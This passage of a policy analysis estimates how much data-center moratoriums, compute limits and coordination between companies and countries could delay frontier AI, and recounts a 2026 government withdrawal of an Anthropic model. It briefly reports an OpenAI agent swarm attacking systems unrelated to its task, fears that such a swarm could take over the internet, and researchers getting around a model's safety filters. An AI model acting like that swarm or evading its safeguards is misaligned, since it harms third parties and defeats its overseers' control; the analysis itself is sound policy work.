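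Electricity would probably be the scarcest resource for projects that moved to other states. PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and Virginia, has had record prices in its auctions for generating capacity. Its independent market monitor attributes 46% of the cost of the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centers. If projects leaving Texas tried to connect in Pennsylvania, they would push those costs higher. Rising bills are one of the main reasons residents oppose data centers, so each state that restricts data centers could make its neighbors more likely to do the same.

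A developer who lost a Texas permit in early 2027 would struggle to replace the site anywhere by the end of 2028, even in a state that wanted the project, because construction alone takes 12 to 18 months. By 2030, the developer could have replaced it easily.

Texas could therefore delay a noticeable part of the national buildout by itself if its next pause lasts much longer than the last one and stops most of the projects that still need permits. To keep that capacity from being built at all, most of the other large markets would also have to refuse it for years. The longest freeze with a fixed end date so far is Oregon's, which runs for less than ten months.

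## How much fewer data centers would slow frontier models

Even if states delay many data centers, frontier models may not be delayed. Premise 3 holds that fewer data centers would not slow these models much. Testing it requires converting the missing gigawatts into a construction delay, then converting that into a delay in what frontier models can do. The arithmetic is short, and most of the room for disagreement is in the assumptions.

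### From missing gigawatts to months

A fast-growing industry makes up a loss quickly. Suppose developers multiply their yearly additions of capacity by a factor *g* every year, and restrictions remove a share *f* of each year's additions. The industry then builds each year what it would otherwise have built somewhat earlier. The lag is:

lag in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if additions double every year and restrictions stop half of them, the lag is one year.

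SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add about 38 GW in 2027 and 62.2 GW in 2028, so *g* is 62.2/38, or about 1.64. The firm judged that local moratoriums were likely to delay 2.3 GW of the 38 GW, which makes *f* about 6% and the lag about a month and a half.

The upper bound on the lag is about 16 months, with *f* at 48%. It assumes that a candidate for governor who wanted a pause won in every state that had one, that the pauses stopped all 30 GW planned for 2028 in those states, and that no developer built elsewhere instead. Stopping only the 24 GW in Texas and the states where both candidates favored a pause would give a lag of about 12 months.

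These figures assume that the restrictions remove the same share every year and that the projects never open. A site that opens six months late causes a smaller loss, and the lag disappears once it opens. The estimate for local moratoriums therefore overstates their effect, because SemiAnalysis counted the 2.3 GW as delayed, not cancelled.

The lag also depends heavily on *g*. If construction grew by only 30% a year, losing the same shares would set the industry back by about three months and two and a half years, respectively. Restrictions delay a fast-growing industry less than a slow-growing one, which makes a boom harder to restrain.

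Both calculations cover only the United States. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If other countries kept their share and grew at the same rate, losing 30 GW in the United States would delay worldwide additions by about ten months, not 16.

### From computing power to capability

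Compute is growing faster than data center capacity in gigawatts, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If *g* is 2.5, the lag for local moratoriums drops from a month and a half to about 25 days, and the upper bound from 16 months to about nine.

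Models also improve through algorithmic progress, not only through more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with 2.5 times as much compute as a year earlier can do what would have taken 15 times as much with the previous year's algorithms.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes. The natural logarithm is 0.92 for compute's factor of 2.5 and 1.79 for algorithms' factor of 6, so compute contributes about a third of the total of 2.71. If algorithms kept improving at the same speed during a delay in compute, capability would be delayed by only about a third as long.

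| Capacity lost | Lag in new gigawatts | Lag in new computing power | Lag in capability if algorithms are unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 of 38 GW | 1.5 months | 25 days | 8 days |
| 24 of 62.2 GW | 12 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 30 of 62.2 GW | 16 months | 9 months | 3 months |

On these assumptions, local moratoriums delay frontier AI by about a week. Even the upper bound, which no combination of states has come close to imposing, delays it by about three months.

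Chip sales are only a rough stand-in for the compute behind frontier models. Many chips go to companies that don't develop such models, and others can't be used until a building with power is ready. Sales also count only newly bought chips, while a developer can use all the chips it has accumulated. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

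A chip's arithmetic speed also doesn't fully capture its usefulness. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The growth rate may also change soon. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't yet include sales of Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs, Google's AI chips, that it shipped in a single quarter.

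Other reasonable inputs attribute a larger share of progress to compute. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than recent growth in chip sales. At that rate, compute would account for almost half of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year instead of sixfold. Changing only that input would raise compute's share to about 42%. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, so these shares are only rough estimates.

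### One site, one week

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published figures that seem to support premise 3. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

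A single large data center could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week. Amazon's site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips at 1.1 GW, or roughly 640,000 per gigawatt. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 30% of that speed in practice. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ in six days.

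The model with the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. The same site could perform that many operations in about two months. Developers would need to lose nearly all their large sites before a shortage of data centers made such a training run impossible.

However, Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not necessarily the strongest. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes training after the initial phase of learning from text. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that a bigger model planned for 2027 may take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or three months at the one-gigawatt site. About half of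 the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no estimate of training compute.

Even so, the trend favors premise 3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even without limiting its own pace.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

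Developers want dozens of data centers, even if one can train a frontier model in a week, because the final training run is a small part of the work of AI research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for that research.

A single training run would take a small share of OpenAI's computing capacity. At the end of 2025, the company used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at 30% of peak speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than 1% of that, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 6%. Nearly all the rest goes to experiments and to serving users.

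**Experiments.** Researchers find better methods by trying many and discarding most of them. OpenAI spent most of its research compute this way in 2024. The sixfold yearly gain in efficiency therefore depends partly on compute, so the division into a third and two-thirds is not clean. A developer with fewer chips would test fewer ideas and probably find fewer good ones.

Some methods also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an improvement that saves only 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss some gains that now count as algorithmic progress. Davidson thinks this effect is small over the few months in which companies probably measure their progress.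 It would matter more in a shortage lasting years.

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model that has already learned from text attempt tasks many times, and they reward its successes. The gains can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text before this stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability after it. Anthropic's compute total for each finished model includes its reinforcement learning, but developers also use compute on trials to work out which tasks and rewards are worth using.

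**Inference.** A model can often do better on a hard problem if it computes for longer. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving even when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. With fewer data centers, a developer could still have such a model but would have to limit how often it ran at its best. This would also affect the developer's own researchers, who increasingly rely on AI agents to write code and run experiments.

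Kaplan's figures show that limits on data centers can't easily stop developers from training a particular model once they know how, but they don't show that developers could have learned how with many fewer chips.

### Models of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. They measure capability by "time horizon", a metric from the AI evaluation organization METR. An AI model has a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months.

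Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Efficiency improves as developers spend more compute on experiments, though good ideas may become harder to find.
3. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, and time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute overall.

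If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of a fourfold yearly increase is a twofold one. Accounting for growth in research staff changes the result very little. Using the paper's figures for OpenAI, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in performance came mainly from compute. In both families, time horizon rose with compute at a similar, fairly steady rate across about four orders of magnitude. In their main estimate, doubling training compute lengthens time horizon by a little over a third. The curve flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, and they don't regard the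 evidence as decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The model projects that AI will be able to do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening may indicate, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

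These dates are illustrations made before any of the 2026 models existed. The relationship is more useful because it gives the other end of the range in the earlier table. If algorithms depend on compute to this extent, capability eventually lags as far behind as computing power does. Local moratoriums would then delay frontier AI by about 25 days instead of eight, and the upper bound would be nine months instead of three.

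Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that compute holds research back more than labor does. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates without more chips. Restrictions would be much less effective in that case. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects something in that direction. He said that capabilities may advance faster as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

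In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any of the details.

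Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year lag fits the simple formula reasonably well. In their hypothetical company, research on capabilities takes 64% of compute, so capping it at 15% would cut the compute for that research by about three-quarters. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the formula gives a lag of about six months if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 19 months if it depends entirely on compute.

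The agreement is some reassurance about the method, but the comparison shows how much compute must be removed to delay frontier models by a year. Local moratoriums remove about 6% of one year's additions, while the cap would remove three-quarters of the research compute at every company that accepted it.

### A lost share and a lost growth rate

A restriction that removes a constant share of new data center capacity causes a constant delay, while one that lowers the growth rate causes a delay that gets longer every year. Whitfill and colleagues find long delays because they study slower growth, whereas the 30 GW case only shifts the same growth to a later date.

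Suppose states and counties together held American data center additions at 38 GW a year from 2028 onward. Compute would still grow, because chips improve. Annual growth of 2.5-fold in added computing power and 1.64-fold in added gigawatts implies that each new gigawatt holds about 1.5 times as much computing power as one added a year earlier. With gigawatt additions held constant, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a little less than half the previous rate on a logarithmic scale.

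If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, frontier progress that would have taken two years would eventually take more than four. If algorithmic progress were unaffected, it would take a little under two and a half. Either would be a real slowdown, and premise 3 would be hard to defend.

However, holding construction flat would take far more than the states have attempted. Restrictions would have to stop 24 GW in 2028 and, if developers' plans kept growing at the same rate, about 64 GW in 2029 and more in 2030. Developers would also have a strong reason to build abroad.

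### Who gives way in a shortage

Frontier developers would probably lose a smaller share of their compute than everyone else, because one that runs short can try to outbid the many other users of AI chips. The calculations so far assume that everyone loses the same share.

Compute is already scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If supply tightened further, chip owners would charge more. Startups, universities and businesses with small budgets would be affected first, since they can't commit billions of dollars years ahead. Frontier developers that rent most of their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would be more exposed than Google.

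A company short of compute would probably cut what it gives users before it cut research. It can raise prices, tighten usage limits or steer people toward a smaller model within days. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between users and research in 2025. If a company with an even split received 6% less compute than planned, it could keep research at its planned level by giving users 12% less.

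This has a limit, because users bring in the money. A developer with large debts might instead cut the experiments that won't pay off for years, and investors might insist on it. The choice would depend on how much the company feared falling behind its rivals. Outsiders may soon be able to see what companies choose, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

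A shortage of chips could also make a shortage of buildings irrelevant. *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis forecast (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), suggests that memory and logic chips may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. In that case, when a county refuses a data center, the buyer can install the chips at another site that would otherwise have stood partly empty. Small restrictions would then remove no compute, but restrictions large enough to make buildings scarcer than chips again would.

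Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the coming surge in data center construction to make AI cheaper and speed up progress. If they are right, less construction should raise prices and slow progress, but not equally. A moratorium that voters support in order to slow frontier models may mostly make chatbots more expensive, at least while the shortage is mild.

Larsen and Dean's cap, which a zoning board has no power to impose, would do nearly the opposite. In one version of their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Users would get more AI, but the next model would come later.

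## Rivalry between companies and countries

If only one company adopted Larsen and Dean's cap, it would fall behind the others. Under Premise 4, its sacrifice would also achieve little, because a rival would release the next model at about the same time. This conclusion depends on what a rival is assumed to gain by racing, and a small change in that assumption changes the conclusion.

### A race with two sets of payoffs

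Suppose two developers must each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, covering everything it cares about, including profit and safety. The other developer faces the same numbers.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race, if racing alone is a clear win | 4 | 1 |
| You race, if racing alone risks an accident | 2 | 1 |

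In the first case, a clear win, a developer gets 4 instead of 3 by racing when its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

Now suppose racing alone could cause an accident that harms the racer too, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. A developer that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, so holding back is stable if both do it. Racing is also stable if both do it, because a developer that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Grace's example with a 50% chance of catastrophe is another.

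The trust required depends on *p*, the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one-half. More generally, if a lone racer gets *T*, *p* must exceed 1/(4 − *T*). A worse accident reduces *T* and therefore the trust required, so if *T* is 1, *p* only has to exceed one-third. If *T* is 3 or more, holding back is never better, even if the rival is certain to hold back.

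Trust between developers is harder when there are more of them. With five leading developers, each has four rivals. If one developer racing ahead is enough to undo the others' restraint, and the rivals decide independently, each rival must be about 84% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all four do.

Much of the dispute about premise 4 is about the value of *T*. Someone who thinks the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others puts *T* near 4, while someone who thinks a hasty developer would probably lose control of its own system puts it well below 3. They can agree on all the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, and no experiment has settled which of them is right.

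They also disagree about whether anyone could check that a rival is complying. In the assurance game, checking gives each side a reason to trust the other, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can make cheating worse than complying. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a secret racer early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from complying once *q* is above one-third, so catching only half of all cheats in time would be enough.

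The weak point of inspection is detecting cheating early enough. If a lead of a few months were decisive, inspectors would have to find a violation within weeks. They can't see a better algorithm from outside the company, so they would need access to its research or a way to track what its chips do.

### What the companies propose

Amodei's plan for slowing AI begins with checking. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

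1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can verify its safety commitments. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

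Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two, which would actually slow the frontier, depend on other people.

Amodei's reasons fit the assurance game. He writes that AI development has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. An accident on that scale would hurt the company that caused it as well as everyone else.

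Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

On November 30, the day OpenAI's leaders proposed their evolving limits, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said the time would go mainly to aligning the model and protecting its weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

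Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want a broader arrangement in which all the labs agree on the evolving limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They think every frontier lab should be willing to make that commitment. Yet in the same post they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they too want AI to keep advancing under controls.

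President Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September because, he said, the United States leads China in AI and he wants "to keep it that way", though he allowed that "we can put guardrails" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Two weeks later he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies at the White House were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

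A company could meet all of those terms without slowing down. Still, fierce competitors accepted the same obligations after a president brought them together. That is some evidence that the obstacle to a common pace is political, at least among American companies.

### Whether the pace is a choice

Companies that call for a slowdown partly confirm that they can't stop alone. Amodei blames commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom" and says that *coordinated* pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This implies that a developer that slowed alone would lose some of that advantage.

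The competition is close enough to make the worry reasonable. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and leading models from OpenAI and Google at 53 each. If Anthropic had closed that day, its customers would have had three good substitutes, and the best available AI would have been worse only by whatever lead Anthropic had.

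What executives say is weak evidence about which game they are in, though, because a developer is better off under both sets of payoffs when its rival holds back. A company that intended to race would therefore also urge everyone else to slow down. An action that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can give up some time without an agreement or a law.

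But six weeks is short, and Anthropic could bear it more easily than most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown would benefit whichever company is ahead. Axios had predicted in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that Amodei's proposals for regulation would draw accusations of this sort. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but he doesn't conclude that slowing down is impossible or wrong. He writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable."

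Amodei also argues against the premise on the grounds that rivals copy restraint as well as speed. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is consistent with this. I would not expect rivals to copy anything expensive, such as going a year without a new model, because it lacks the recruiting benefit that can partly offset a practice's cost.

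AI developers can therefore choose how fast to move, but mostly they have to make that choice together. A single leading company can delay frontier AI by weeks, roughly its lead over the next company. All the leading developers together could delay it by years. The federal government could make that choice for companies in the United States, and the remaining rivals would then be abroad.

### How far behind the followers are

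The same reasoning applies to countries. If the United States stopped and Chinese developers carried on as before, they would reach today's American level once they had closed the present gap, and then go past it. A country that stops alone can therefore delay AI development by about the length of its lead at most.

The best public evidence compares closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, with open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's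 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

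The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the gap. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than measured.

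A slowdown uses up a lead more gradually than a halt. If the gap is *G* months and the leader moves at a fraction *r* of its former speed while the follower keeps its own, the follower catches up after *G*/(1 − *r*) months:

| Gap today | Leader stops | Leader at half speed | Leader at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
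| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

In every case, the world's frontier is delayed by only *G*. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. None of these estimates of the gap is that long, so the United States could not gain that much time by acting alone if China's developers kept up their pace.

Chinese developers might not keep this up. Followers can see which methods worked for the leader, but they would lose that help once they caught up. China also has far less AI compute than the United States, though Kaplan's figures suggest that a frontier training run doesn't need much of it. The shortage would probably limit Chinese developers more in their experiments, and so hinder them more in leading than in catching up.

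### The China argument

Opponents of data center limits often appeal to this rivalry. In an opinion column for a Tucson newspaper, Donald Kimball argues that a national moratorium would make AI slower and more expensive to build in the United States while AI kept growing around the world, which would give China "a free win".

Rivalry with China is a strong argument against a long American halt. The American lead is a matter of months, nobody has a tested way to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and a government that gave up the lead might also lose its influence over how others use the technology. Open-weight models soon match closed ones, so holding back a dangerous capability at home may protect people only briefly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that it is no longer possible to keep AI's hacking abilities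 away from malicious users. That goes a little far, because defenders can still use a six-month gap to repair their software.

The argument from rivalry is much weaker against what towns and counties have done so far. Estimates from construction data suggest that local moratoriums delay frontier models by roughly 8 to 25 days, while the most cautious measure of the American lead is 93 days. But a simultaneous halt in every state where a candidate for governor wanted a pause would cause a delay of three to nine months, about as long as the lead itself.

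This argument is also in some tension with premise 3. If having fewer data centers barely slows frontier models, a moratorium can't help China much. If it slows American models enough to lose the race, then citizens who block data centers do have some power over AI, at least until China catches up. Anyone who calls local limits both futile and dangerous has to explain how the limits could slow American AI too little to matter but enough to let China win.

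China is less opposed to restraint than proponents of the argument usually assume. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also started a dialogue on AI but left their technology competition unresolved, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports.

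None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Xi gave up nothing by making his remark, and a government that was behind would have good reason to urge caution on the one ahead. But the summit didn't test whether Beijing would accept a mutual limit, because Trump didn't want one. He said AI development should stay exactly as it is, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026).

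One Chinese company has shown some restraint without an agreement. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working software exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company gave up a capability that its competitors could still sell. But it did not slow its general progress, so this is better evidence that Chinese developers worry about misuse than that they would join a slowdown.

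The best case for restraint is compatible with most of the China argument. The American government could slow down a little and still stay ahead, using part of its lead to work on safety, and it could offer to slow further if China did the same. If Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, both countries are in the assurance game, and a credible way to check compliance would be worth more to each of them than another month's lead. If they don't, the United States would find out while it was still ahead, provided it slowed down gradually and watched China closely.

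## What national governments can do to AI developers

Premise 5, that no government large enough to matter will act, is false as worded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, and the company switched them off for every customer within hours. But both models were available again by July 1, and the order did not forbid Anthropic from developing new ones. A government that wanted to slow AI development would need other powers.

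### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Fable's filters diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, reportedly found a way around the filters.

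On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and a second model by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

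The government never published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the most likely reconstruction:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "technology" as well as physical goods.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.
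3. A new restriction normally requires public notice and comment, but the department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license at once. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model's weights (its parameters) never leave the company's servers. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. The department could argue that some of the model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were. In January the House had passed a bill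 to extend export law to remote access, apparently because members doubted that the law already covered it.

Anthropic got its models back through 19 days of private negotiation. It trained a new filter to block the method Amazon had found. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations.

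The order was easy to carry out because Anthropic kept control of the models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. The law on open-weight models is also less settled. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating them. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech.

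The ban on foreign employees might have mattered more for the pace of AI development than the loss of customers. Frontier companies depend on researchers from abroad, so a long ban would have slowed Anthropic's work on its next models. The government therefore already has some power over development, although it used that power to keep a model away from foreigners.

### A licensing system without published rules

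Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also states that it creates no mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

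On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model generally in July, after the administration agreed. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's main product. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

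The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

This was democratic control in the sense that an elected president's appointees used a law Congress had passed, and a powerful company obeyed them the same evening. But Congress had never voted on whether the government should be able to withdraw an AI model, and voters couldn't see the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes decisions about who may use these models as moving out of open politics and into national security.

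Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favoritism. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court after labeling it a supply-chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. The public had no way to tell how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a point similar to Anthropic's in an open letter.

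The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials publish their criteria, send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless there is new evidence. Those rules would have exposed the evidence in June, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 19 days. Anthropic doesn't object to the power itself. Dario Amodei wrote days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

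### What the bills in Congress would stop

The bills before Congress differ mainly in what they would stop: building data centers, developing models, or releasing and running them.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would stop | When the stop would apply | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March | New data centers nationwide | Until Congress passes laws to protect the public | Introduced |
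| Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan, June | No model; it would suspend state frontier safety laws | For three years | Discussion draft |
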